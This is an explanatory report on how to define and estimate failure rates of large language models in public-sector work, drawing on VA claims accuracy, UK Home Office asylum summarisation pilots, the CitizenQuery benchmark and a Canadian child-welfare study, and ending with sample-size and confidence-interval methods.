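# Estimating failure rates of large language models in high-stakes public-sector tasks

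## What counts as a failure, and a failure rate of what?

Public bodies now use large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to summarise interviews, answer questions about benefits, sort records and draft letters. A model's failure rate in one of these tasks is the share of its outputs that fall short of some standard. Officials need that number to decide whether to use the model and how closely staff should check it. The rate is hard to estimate, partly because testing is expensive and serious failures can be rare. Two people can also test the same system honestly and report very different rates because they counted different things.

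A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is often a short word or part of a longer one. Its developer trains it to do this on a very large body of text. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. No step checks a sentence against the facts, so a wrong sentence can read exactly like a right one. The software usually picks with some randomness, which is one reason the same input can give different outputs on different runs (*rerun variation*). The *per-case failure probability* is the chance that the model fails on a new run of a given case.

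The *prompt* is everything that goes into the model, including the agency's standing instructions, the user's question and any attached documents. A *model version* is one particular trained model, usually with a name and a date. Many agencies do not run the model on their own machines but send prompts to the provider through an interface (an API) and receive text back, so the provider can change the model or how it is run. A *model update* is any change to either that can alter outputs, and a *silent change* is an update that the provider does not announce. A measured failure rate therefore applies to one version with one prompt, and may not hold for another version or prompt.

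Ethos' *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article by the Harvard computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman in a Singapore government journal, sorts most government uses into finding information and organising or summarising text. For counting failures a slightly finer division helps:

- summarising, such as condensing an interview or a case file (the UK Home Office has piloted this for asylum interviews);
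- answering the public, usually through a chatbot on a government website;
- extracting and classifying, such as pulling dates out of medical records or routing letters to the right team;
- drafting, where the model writes a first version of a letter or a decision and an official edits it.

### Five choices behind every rate

A failure rate means little until someone has fixed:

- the standard of correctness;
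- the *unit of failure*, meaning what counts as one failure (a statement, a document, an issue or a whole case);
- the population of cases that the rate covers;
- the period;
- whether the count comes before or after human review.

Failure is easy to define for some tasks. A date of birth that the model extracts either matches the record or does not. Failure is harder to define for summaries, because readers need different things from them. Minutes that list the agreed actions serve the person who must carry them out, but not someone who needs to know who objected. Doshi-Velez and Glassman conclude that advance testing can show that a model summarises badly but cannot certify that it summarises well, so users must be able to check each summary as they work. That seems right for a general-purpose tool, but it is too pessimistic for a narrow, recurring task, where an agency can specify beforehand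 what every summary must contain. Doshi-Velez and Glassman acknowledge this for highly procedural court proceedings.

A failure rate can mislead when the population of test cases differs from the real workload. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,304 papers on benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, for language-model agents (models that carry out several steps with little supervision). Their criteria included whether the tasks were realistic, whether they came from public-sector work, and whether the results covered cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No benchmark met all the criteria. A public body therefore can't infer its own failure rate from a published score, and will probably have to test on its own cases.

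Even an agency's own sample can miss the harder cases. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays disability compensation to former members of the armed forces, and its reviewers recheck a random sample of decided claims. According to GAO's *Veterans' Disability Benefits* (2014), an audit for Congress, VA replaced about 10% of the 14,286 claims first drawn in fiscal year 2013 because they had moved between regional offices. The year before, 82.6% of moved claims were accurate, against 86.5% of the rest. On those figures, leaving out moved claims would overstate accuracy by only about 0.4 of a percentage point. An agency that tests a language model only on clean, typed, English-language files may introduce a much larger error.

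A failure rate depends on the period it covers. In 2025 the *Detailed Claims Data* page of the Veterans Benefits Administration, the branch of VA that decides claims, gave an accuracy per claim of 83.55% over three months and 81.11% over twelve, and both figures were correct. Every figure for a language model also needs a date because the provider may update the model, and the cases, documents or rules may change over time (*input drift*).

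The *tool failure rate* is the share of a model's outputs that fail the stated standard before human review. The *residual failure rate* is the share of finished work that is still wrong after review. The gap between them depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. A supplier tends to know the tool failure rate, but the residual rate is the one that affects the person whose claim is at stake.

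### Issues and claims at Veterans Affairs

VA's reported accuracy is about 11 percentage points lower when measured by claim rather than by issue. At a House hearing in April 2026, Representative Tim Kennedy pointed out that VA had reported 94% accuracy by issue but only 83.31% by claim (Government Executive, *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing*, 2026). The department's own page gave similar figures for a three-month period in 2025, with 94.13% by issue and 83.55% by claim.

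A veteran can include many issues in one claim, where each issue is a single medical condition. The Veterans Benefits Administration's *The Monday Morning Workload Report* (2021), a guide to its weekly statistics, gives the example of an employee who rates 15 of 16 conditions correctly. The work is 93.7% accurate when measured by issue, but the claim as a whole counts as wrong.

Suppose that each issue has a 94% chance of being right, that every claim contains three issues, and that errors strike independently of one another. Then the chance that a whole claim is right is

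0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.83,

which is the claim figure. This calculation is not VA's, and the close fit is partly luck. GAO reported an average of 4.9 issues per claim in fiscal year 2013, and with 4.9 independent issues only about 74% of claims would come out right. Real claims depart from the simple model in several ways. Errors probably cluster, since a file with missing records can go wrong in more than one place. Claims also vary a lot in length, and the many short ones pull the average up. And in 2014, at least, VA did not count quite the same errors under the two measures.

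Sandra Flint, a VA official, defended the switch to issue-based accuracy at the hearing. She said the claim-based score hides where the problems are, because one mistake makes the whole claim count as wrong. That is a reasonable argument for using the issue-based score to manage staff and training. But a veteran who files a claim wants to know the chance that the decision contains a mistake, and the issue-based rate doesn't measure that. GAO had made much the same point in 2014, saying that each measure leaves out what the other captures and that VA should explain both when it publishes them.

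Both figures measure compensation claims work as a whole, in which VA employees make the decisions, so neither is the error rate of a language model. VA does use a tool called Automated Decision Support, which applies machine learning to gather evidence and present it to employees. Margarita Devlin, the senior VA witness, told the committee that the tool makes no decisions and cannot deny a claim. The 17% of claims left over from the 83% figure is therefore a residual failure rate, per claim, for people and software together. A hurried reader could mistake it for the tool's failure rate, because FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies* gives the 94% and the 83% under a heading about accuracy problems at agencies using AI.

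The same multiplication applies to language models. Suppose a summary contains twenty statements, each with an independent 99% chance of being correct. About 82% of such summaries contain no error, so a supplier could truthfully advertise a 1% failure rate for a tool that makes a mistake in nearly one summary in five. The sensible unit to report is usually the one at which harm occurs. If a single wrong statement can cause an asylum case to fail, that unit is the case, and the rate per statement is useful mainly to people trying to improve the tool. Publishing both rates, with the average number of statements per case, takes little extra work.

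### Kinds of failure

Failures also differ in kind, and the kinds call for different tests.

An omission leaves out something the reader needed. Doshi-Velez and Glassman describe a caseworker who relies on a summary of a person's history. The summary omits that the person supports a relative with a severe chronic illness, so the caseworker misjudges how much time and money the person has. Nothing in the summary looks odd, so a checker has to read the source to find the gap, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

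An invention, which developers call a hallucination, is a statement with no basis in the source or in fact. Inventions are easier to catch than omissions because they appear in the output, where a suspicious reader can check them. A test in which markers read only the outputs will therefore badly undercount omissions.

A model misapplies a rule when it has the facts right but draws the wrong conclusion from them. Some veterans' benefits, for example, depend on whether a ship came within 12 nautical miles of certain areas. A model could extract the ship's position correctly and then use the wrong distance or an outdated list of areas. Checking the extracted facts will not reveal this error, so the marker needs to know the rule as well as the file.

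Lastly, a model can answer when it should refuse, because the file does not contain the answer, the question lies outside what the service covers, or the law reserves the matter for an official. A test set made up only of questions the model should answer cannot detect this failure. Refusals of questions that the model should have answered should be counted separately, because otherwise a chatbot that declines everything would score perfectly.

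Evaluators need to record the severity of failures separately from their frequency. Suppose one tool misspells a street name in 5% of letters and another states the wrong appeal deadline in 0.5%. Scoring both on one scale requires someone to decide how many misspellings are as bad as a lost appeal. It is better to grade each failure by its consequence, under rules fixed before marking starts, and to report a rate for each grade.

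One of VA's two accuracy measures instead includes severity in the definition of an error. As GAO described them in 2014, a condition rated at 10% disability when it should have been 20% counted as an error in the issue-based measure, but not in the claim-based measure if the veteran's payment stayed the same. Up to 6.9% of the claims reviewed for fiscal year 2013 had errors that did not immediately affect benefits. Counting them all would have lowered claim-based accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Some of these errors would never affect benefits, but others could do so later if the veteran claimed for a new condition and VA recalculated the total, so graders may need to date a grade of "no effect".

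### Terms for marking and checking

Testers mark an output right or wrong by comparing it with a *reference label*, the judgment they treat as correct. At VA the labels come from human reviewers who check a monthly sample of cases against the regulations, according to The Nimitz Group's *Faster, Better, or Both?* (2026), a newsletter summary of the hearing. Such labels can be wrong. VA OIG, the department's inspector general, examined 100 claims in a study of this checking programme and estimated that about 55% of claims had deficiencies, some of them errors in entitlement and some procedural. It also found that the review process needed improvement. Where human marking costs too much, testers may use a *judge model*, a language model that marks another model's outputs.

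Two numbers describe how well a checker (a reviewer or a judge model) identifies failures. The *detection rate*, also called sensitivity, is the share of real failures that the checker flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags. For example, if 20 of 200 letters contain an error, and a reviewer flags 15 of those 20 and 9 of the 180 correct letters, the detection rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. Both rates are needed to judge a checker, because one that flags every letter has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

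A *confidence interval* is a range computed from a sample by a method that covers the true rate in a stated share of repeated samples, often 95%. GAO put VA's accuracy per claim for fiscal year 2013 at 89.1%, with a 95% interval from 88.4% to 89.8%. The intervals for single regional offices were much wider because each had far fewer claims, and the top-ranked office may not have differed meaningfully from the next 34. A confidence interval accounts only for chance in sampling. If the reference labels are wrong, or the sample leaves out difficult cases, the true rate can lie well outside it.

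### The error rate of unaided staff

An agency needs to compare a model's error rate with that of staff doing the same task without the model, on the same cases and by the same standard. If a model makes mistakes in 8% of the benefit decisions it drafts, it may be an improvement on staff who make mistakes in 15%, but its error rate is four times that of staff who make mistakes in 2%.

Staff error rates can be high. GAO's 89.1% accuracy rate means that about one claim in nine contained an error affecting the veteran's benefits. VA decided more than a million compensation claims that year, so over 100,000 contained such errors, years before any language model could have contributed. Requiring a new tool to make no mistakes would hold it to a standard that the existing service does not meet.

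The human error rate is often missing. Measuring it means paying experts to recheck ordinary work, which roughly doubles the amount of marking. Many tests also use past staff decisions as the reference labels, so staff have an error rate of zero by construction, and every disagreement counts against the model, even when the model was right. A fairer design gives the same cases to staff with the tool and staff without it, then has experts mark both sets of results without knowing which is which.

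VA's figures cannot replace such a test. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that Devlin credited AI-assisted tools with raising accuracy to 93.95% by issue, the best twelve-month rate in two years. In *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, his written statement for the hearing, Ryan Gallucci of the Veterans of Foreign Wars said quality had lagged as processing sped up, though he gave no accuracy figures. Meanwhile, VA had also changed its use of overtime and its quality reviews, and a member of Congress quoted by FedScoop said staff cuts had affected 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. The published rates also combine claims that went through the tool with claims that did not. To measure the software's effect on accuracy, reviewers would have to score the two groups separately, on claims of similar difficulty.

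## How often have language models failed in the government uses tested so far?

The UK Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, tested a language model on real casework in 2024. Its specialists rejected 9% of the model's interview summaries. After the tool went into general use, staff reportedly checked 203 summaries and failed 45, or 22%. Researchers outside government have tested models on questions about public services and on child-welfare notes, but their scoring methods differ too much to rank their results against the Home Office's.

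### The Home Office pilots

The Home Office piloted two asylum tools between May and December 2024. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, for the caseworkers who will decide the claims. Asylum Policy Search is a chat window that finds and summarises official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. The department published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025).

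The summarisation pilot ran in two decision-making units in two eight-week phases, the first in May and June and the second in September and October. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. The department picked the two units because they were available, so they may not be typical.

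Caseworkers with the tool reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average, according to their self-reported times. This is a saving of 32%, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool. It excludes the time technical specialists spent checking every summary before any caseworker saw it. If the department kept that check in normal use, the net saving would be smaller and might disappear.

### What the 9% can and cannot mean

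The specialists judged that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or missing information. They removed those summaries, and the cases went ahead as usual. So the 9% is a tool failure rate, counted per summary.

The Home Office did not publish the number of summaries behind the percentage, so readers cannot compute a confidence interval. Assuming it was 334, the number of logged cases, the 95% interval would run from about 6% to 13%. The 334 may include only the cases left after the removals. The specialists would then have read about 367 summaries, and the interval would barely change.

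How failures were judged is probably a bigger problem than sampling error. Every summary of a 50-page transcript leaves something out, and the evaluation gives no rule for how much missing information made a summary fail. It also doesn't grade failures by severity, so a misspelt village and a missing account of torture could count the same. The specialists may also have missed some errors, especially omissions, which would put the true rate above 9% unless they also rejected some good summaries.

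No caseworker used the rejected summaries, so the figure does not mean that 9% of asylum decisions in the pilot were wrong, and the pilot can't show how a bad summary affects a decision. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions from both groups, upheld a similar share in each, and did not trace any of the faulty decisions to the tool. The Home Office took this as a sign that the tool had not affected decision quality, but the caseworkers had only seen summaries that had passed a check.

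The evaluation also leaves out how many decisions the assessors reviewed. If they had reviewed 30 from each group and upheld 27 in one and 24 in the other, that gap of ten percentage points could easily have arisen by chance. A test of that size therefore could not rule out a real fall in quality.

Removing the bad summaries may also have exaggerated the time saving. If the model tended to fail on long or confused interviews, removing those cases left the test group with easier cases than the comparison group, which kept its hard ones. The Home Office did not report whether the removed cases were harder than the rest.

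The evaluation's other much-quoted figure, that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries, measures opinion and comes from very few people. Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase answered the survey, so 23% is six people. The department left out the second phase's survey because only six caseworkers replied. In the first survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% said it gave the right amount of information. Some caseworkers complained in interviews that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. Without such references, a caseworker has to search the transcript to check a statement.

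The Home Office did not measure a failure rate for the policy search tool. It tested the tool in two other units, with 50 caseworkers using it and 30 working without it, and estimated that the tool saved 37 minutes per case. Users said that 82% of their queries got sufficient information and references. Of the 39 who answered the survey, 79% were confident that the tool represented the policy notes accurately and 5% were not. A user who has not read the underlying note can't tell whether the tool left out an exception, so these answers may depend more on how the output reads than on whether it is right.

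### From pilot to general use

When an MP asked about error rates in April 2026, the Home Office minister Alex Norris repeated the 9% and 23% figures and gave no newer ones. He said in his written answer of 20 April, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), that the summarisation tool was not yet in operational use. It became operational on 27 April.

Another MP asked what would stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris (2026), in a second answer headed *Asylum*, replied on 28 April that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that existing quality checks cover whether they considered every document. For the policy search tool, he said, experts were still running tests and staff could report errors to a dedicated inbox. The department was still "setting out" the same arrangements for the summary tool on the day it went live. He described no check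 of summaries before caseworkers read them, though the 9% figure in the pilot came from such a check.

The requirement to read everything is a safeguard, but it is hard to reconcile with the time saving. A summary can remind a caseworker of a case they have already read. Otherwise, it saves time mainly by letting people read the transcript faster or less closely, which makes them less likely to notice what the summary left out.

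Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, spent six months gathering answers from ministers and responses to freedom of information requests. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the group published in October 2026, reports that the error rate was higher in the Home Office's spot checks than in the pilot, and that the department's experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

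*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a newsletter article by Illingworth (2026), reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed. If the department chose the 203 at random, the 95% interval for the failure rate would be about 17% to 28%. That is well above the pilot's 6% to 13%, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the rise.

The difference could have several other explanations. The checkers may have used a stricter standard after the rollout, and Illingworth lists the marking form among the documents the Home Office has not published. The tool now handles cases from the whole country, whereas the pilot covered two units. Staff may have chosen to check summaries that already looked suspicious. The model may have changed. Open Rights Group identifies it as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but the Home Office's evaluation does not name a model or version.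 The 22% is a reason to doubt that the pilot's figure holds in general use, and the department could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the form, the sampling method and the results.

A 0.3% sample can be enough to measure the failure rate, because the precision of an estimate depends mostly on how many summaries the experts check. If chosen at random, 203 summaries would give a usable figure whether the tool had written 5,000 or 50,000. But checking 0.3% does almost nothing to protect claimants, because the other 99.7% reach caseworkers without expert review. Open Rights Group's claim that there is "no quality assurance" for the summaries seems too strong given the spot checks, but it is close to the truth for any individual claimant.

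Alsherif and Deen (2026) call on the government to suspend both tools in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament by a campaigner at Open Rights Group and a co-author at SOAS University of London. They say that the Home Office does not tell applicants it is using AI, and that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries of their own interviews. This matters for measurement as well as fairness, because the applicant is often best placed to spot an omission. They also say that caseworkers don't have to check the output against the original material. That is compatible with Norris's answer, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. Open Rights Group also commissioned a legal opinion, which concluded that the tools are probably unlawful.

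The Home Office replies that trained caseworkers make the decisions and use the tools only to help them navigate interview records and policy information. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the department regularly monitors performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. According to the same report, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who monitors this part of the department, has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections. In 2025, the inspector found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools varied.

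### Answers to questions about public services

Unlike an asylum caseworker, who can at least go back to the transcript, a member of the public who asks a chatbot about benefits may have nothing to check the answer against. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions of this kind in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, a study led by the Open Data Institute, a London research organisation.

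The researchers copied 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the UK government's website, and had a language model (Qwen 2.5 72B) write questions and expected answers from each one. The model wrote the questions as if they came from people of different ages, incomes, education levels and regions, and imitated the style of posts on Reddit and other public forums. After cleaning, the researchers had 22,066 question-and-answer pairs on 16 subjects, including benefits, tax and childcare. Three people reviewed a sample of 100 pairs twice, and the researchers adjusted the instructions in response. They do not say how many of the 100 expected answers were wrong.

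They marked each model's answers in four steps:

1. A small classifier set aside any answer that was really a refusal.
2. A judge model, Llama 3.1 8B, split the remaining answer into separate claims.
3. The same judge decided whether the expected answer supported each claim. (It had already split the expected answer into facts in the same way.)
4. The researchers combined the results into a score called F1@K.

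F1@K balances two shares. Precision (P) is the share of the model's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall (R) is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, up to a maximum of 1. The score is

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R).

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, but subtracting it from 1 does not give a failure rate, because an answer with a serious mistake can score higher than one with no mistakes. Suppose an expected answer contains ten facts. One model gives all ten and adds five true facts from elsewhere on gov.uk. Its precision is 10/15 and its recall is 1, so it scores 0.80. A second model gives nine of the ten facts correctly but gets the application deadline wrong, which could cause someone to miss out on a benefit. Its precision and recall are both 0.9, so it scores 0.90.

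The table shows the results reported by Majithia and colleagues for models that received no example answers to imitate.

| Model | Questions | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 7,355 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7,355 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7,355 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7,355 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.0% |
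| Gemini-3-Flash | 7,355 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 500 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT o3 | 500 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7,355 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.2% |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 500 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.6% |
| ChatGPT 4o | 500 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 7,355 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% |

The medians are high and the means are lower, so most answers scored well and a minority scored very badly. The size of that minority would be the closest measure here to a failure rate, but the paper does not report it. The means and standard deviations imply that at most about 14% of ChatGPT 5.2's answers and about 4% of Claude-4.5-Haiku's scored zero. ChatGPT 5.2's figures fit a pattern in which about one answer in seven scored close to zero and the rest scored about 0.94. A zero does not necessarily mean the advice was wrong, because it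 only means that the judge found no claim in the answer that the expected answer supported.

The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, may be unreliable because it is a small model from 2024 and graded its own answers as well as the other models'. It came third by mean score, ahead of all four ChatGPT models, and Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers.

Claude-4.5-Haiku's score of 0.87 is also odd, because its answers contained on average 16.6 more claims than the expected answers. If an expected answer held about ten facts, the judge would have had to find support in them for roughly 20 of Claude's 27 claims to give that score. Majithia and colleagues observed that Claude repeated itself, but the judge may also have accepted claims that the expected answer did not contain. They compared samples of the judge's work with human judgments and reported only minor differences, but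 did not give a rate.

The models almost never refused to answer. The classifier mistook about 1 in 150 proper answers for refusals, and most of the refusal rates in the table are no higher than that. Only Kimi-K2's is clearly higher. The Open Data Institute's summary of the findings argues that "no advice is better than bad advice" and that AI too rarely says it doesn't know. The argument is reasonable, but this test supports it only in part, because every question came from a gov.uk page that contained the answer, so a refusal would often have been a failure too.

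The examples of wrong advice are easier to interpret than the scores. The Open Data Institute published several when it announced the study:

- GPT-OSS-20B said that someone caring for a child whose parents have died can get Guardian's Allowance only if they are the guardian of a child who has died.
- Llama 3.1 8B said that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could send a parent to court for nothing.
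- Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant is available in Scotland, where it is not.
- Qwen3-32B also told a small charity to follow the standard Self Assessment tax deadline, without asking what legal form the charity took. The legal form determines which return the charity must file and when.

All four come from fairly small models that anyone can download. They show how a fluent answer can go wrong, but not how often larger commercial models make such mistakes. Computer Weekly's headline, *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, is stronger than the scores support. The scores show large differences in quality between answers, but not how many answers would have misled someone.

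The announcement also claimed that accuracy fell when researchers pushed the models to be more concise, but the results are weak evidence for a general rule about short answers. The researchers actually gave each model three example answers to imitate. Six of the 11 models then wrote less, and five of those six scored lower. Most of the drops were around one percentage point. The mean score rose for five of the 11 models and fell for six.

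The models tested are also older than the current ones. By October 2026 the newest of them, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, were about ten months old, and ChatGPT 4o and Llama 3.1 were more than two years old. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had each released at least one newer generation, so the scores are a poor guide to how the best chatbots perform today. But old models can stay in government service for a long time. If Open Rights Group is right, the asylum tools run on GPT-4o.

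A bigger limitation for public bodies is that the models answered from memory, without searching gov.uk. A government chatbot would normally retrieve the relevant pages and pass them to the model with the question. This should help with facts the model never learned or that have changed since its training. It also introduces failures that CitizenQuery-UK did not test, such as retrieving the wrong page. The benchmark's results therefore don't apply to GOV.UK Chat, the assistant the UK government has been developing for its website.

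### Child-welfare notes in Canada

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) used real case files from a large Canadian child-welfare agency. The agency was worried that it stayed involved with some families longer than necessary, and it wanted to know whether a language model could track a family's progress using the notes caseworkers write after each visit, call or email.

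Each family has a service plan that lists activities, such as attending counselling or agreeing a safety plan. For each note, the researchers had the model write a summary and then answer yes or no to whether the summary showed progress on a given activity. They used Llama 3.1 8B because it could run on their own machines, which kept the files on the premises. They drew 100 of 720 cases at random, 25 from each of four bands of case length. One researcher labelled all 6,031 notes in those cases by hand and consulted two colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

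The table compares the model's answers with the researcher's labels.

| Length of case | Agreement | Irrelevant notes marked as progress | Relevant notes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Weighted by the number of notes, the disagreement rate between the model and the researcher was about 26%. In most of these disagreements, the model marked a note as progress and the researcher did not. Such errors could do harm, because a family's stalled case would appear to be moving forward. In the 233–387 day band, if half the notes were relevant, the model would be wrong on roughly one in three of the notes it marked as progress. The agency was most interested in the longest cases, and the model did worse on these than on the short ones.

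Some of the errors arose because the researchers had replaced names with general labels to protect the families. When an activity required a particular parent to do something, the model gave credit if anyone did it. The researcher reading the same notes could usually tell who was who from pronouns and context. An agency running the model on its own unredacted files might see fewer of these errors.

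Other errors would probably remain. When an activity mentioned a safety plan, the model accepted almost anything about safety. It also missed relevant notes because it did not recognise a hospital's initials or "Form 1", a term from mental-health care. Moon and colleagues suggest better instructions or reference material might help with such problems.

Some of the disagreements may not be errors. In one case, the plan called for the agency to help separated parents work with a family mediator, but the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. A manager at the agency might call the note irrelevant because mediation was not the caseworker's job, while a frontline worker might count it as progress. Since one person set almost all the labels, nobody knows how often two trained social workers would have disagreed. If they differed on 15% of notes, for instance, much of the model's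 26% disagreement rate would look less alarming.

The researchers were exploring what such a tool could do and did not present it as ready for use. Their model is also small and old by current standards, but an agency that cannot send its files to an outside company can only use models it can run itself, which are often weaker than those behind commercial chatbots.

### Audit reports at the US health department

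The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced in May 2026 that it would use ChatGPT and other AI tools for ongoing analysis of audit reports from all 50 states. The story by the news agency AP gives no error rate for the tools. States, local governments, nonprofits and universities that spend at least $1 million of federal money a year must file these audits. HHS plans to analyse those covering its own programmes, including Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. Recipients that don't file a report or fix the problems in it could lose funding.

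When AP asked about safeguards against mistakes, Gustav Chiarello, the official in charge, said that the department was evaluating public reports rather than uncovering new information, and that the tools were meant to make recipients better stewards of federal money. His first point has some force, because a state can point to its own audit to show that the model invented a problem. But a state has no reason to report a problem that the model overlooked, so complaints would reveal only the false accusations. A state may also have to spend time and money defending itself before anyone corrects the mistake.

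HHS could measure both kinds of error fairly cheaply by having accountants list the findings in a random sample of old audits and comparing their lists with the model's output. It would need to do this before other departments copy the programme, as Chiarello hopes they will.

### Benchmarks for AI agents

An agency without its own test results may turn to published benchmarks. Rystrøm and colleagues found none that met all their criteria for public-sector use. Of the 1,304 papers they reviewed, only 1.9% reported any measure of fairness, such as whether a system works equally well in different languages, and 20.7% reported cost. One paper reported both, and 77.6% reported neither.

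Researchers found only eight public-sector benchmarks that tested linked steps of a process. These covered court administration, climate finance, logistics and security, so an office that handles benefits or asylum claims would find little in them about its own work.

Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers, so their review is itself subject to model error. They checked the model against human labels on a sample of 54 papers. Agreement was weak on whether a benchmark tested a process of linked steps, at 29% on a scale where 0% is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect agreement. The model labelled 27% of papers as testing such a process, compared with only 9% for the human readers.

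The researchers argue that the finding of no complete benchmark is safer because the model judged papers more generously than the human readers did. The model was more generous on the question about linked steps, but not on all the criteria. It classed 15% of papers as specific to the public sector, compared with 24% for the human readers. There may well be more than eight relevant benchmarks, so an agency should search for one in its own field before deciding it has to start from nothing.

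## How many cases must be checked to put a limit on the failure rate?

An agency that checks 299 randomly chosen cases and finds no failures can say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. A limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 cases, and a limit of 0.01% takes 29,956. These figures assume that the checkers mark every output correctly, which the next section questions. They also assume that cases fail independently of one another and that nobody acts on the results before the sample is complete. Public-sector tests often break both of these assumptions, and the agency then needs more cases.

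### From a count of failures to an interval

Suppose a tool fails on a share p of all cases, and staff check n cases chosen at random. If one failure makes another no more likely, the chance of finding exactly k failures is

n! / (k! (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

If each case fails independently with probability p, the number of failures k in n cases follows a binomial distribution. A confidence interval gives the values of p that could plausibly have produced the observed k.

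The textbook 95% interval is the observed failure rate, k/n, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of (k/n)(1 − k/n)/n. It works well for large samples with plenty of failures. With no failures, the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point and the tool appears perfect. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested the method on simulated language-model evaluations and found that, with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that this share could drop to 60% or lower with fewer than 50 cases and rates near 0% or 100%.

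The Wilson interval avoids the collapse by adding, in effect, about two failures and two successes to the data. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from

[k + z²/2 − z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)] / (n + z²)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. For the 45 failures reported among 203 asylum summaries, it gives the 17% to 28% mentioned earlier.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper end is the failure rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time. The interval covers the true rate in at least 95% of samples, whatever that rate is, but is usually somewhat wider as a result.

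| Method | No failures in 200 | 2 failures in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −0.4% to 2.4% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.9% | 0.3% to 3.6% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.8% | 0.1% to 3.6% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson for ordinary reporting because they find Clopper-Pearson too cautious. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends Wilson for pass/fail data. That seems right for estimating a rate. When an official has to decide whether a tool is safe enough to use, Clopper-Pearson is the better choice because its guarantee matters more than a slightly narrower interval.

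An agency can also work out beforehand how many cases it needs for a given margin of error. According to Anglin's figures, if a tool fails about 10% of the time, the agency needs 145 cases to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points and 562 to estimate it to within 2.5. Only cases where the failure could occur count towards these totals. For example, if the agency wants to know how often summaries omit an account of torture, and one transcript in ten contains such an account, it needs about 1,450 transcripts to get 145 that count.

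### The rule of three

High-stakes tests often aim to show that failures are rare, and a good tool may produce none in the sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three. The limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is at the upper end. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval puts only 2.5% there, so its upper end is about 3.7/n.

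| Limit on the failure rate | Cases needed, with no failures | Marking time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 30 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,500 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 15,000 hours |

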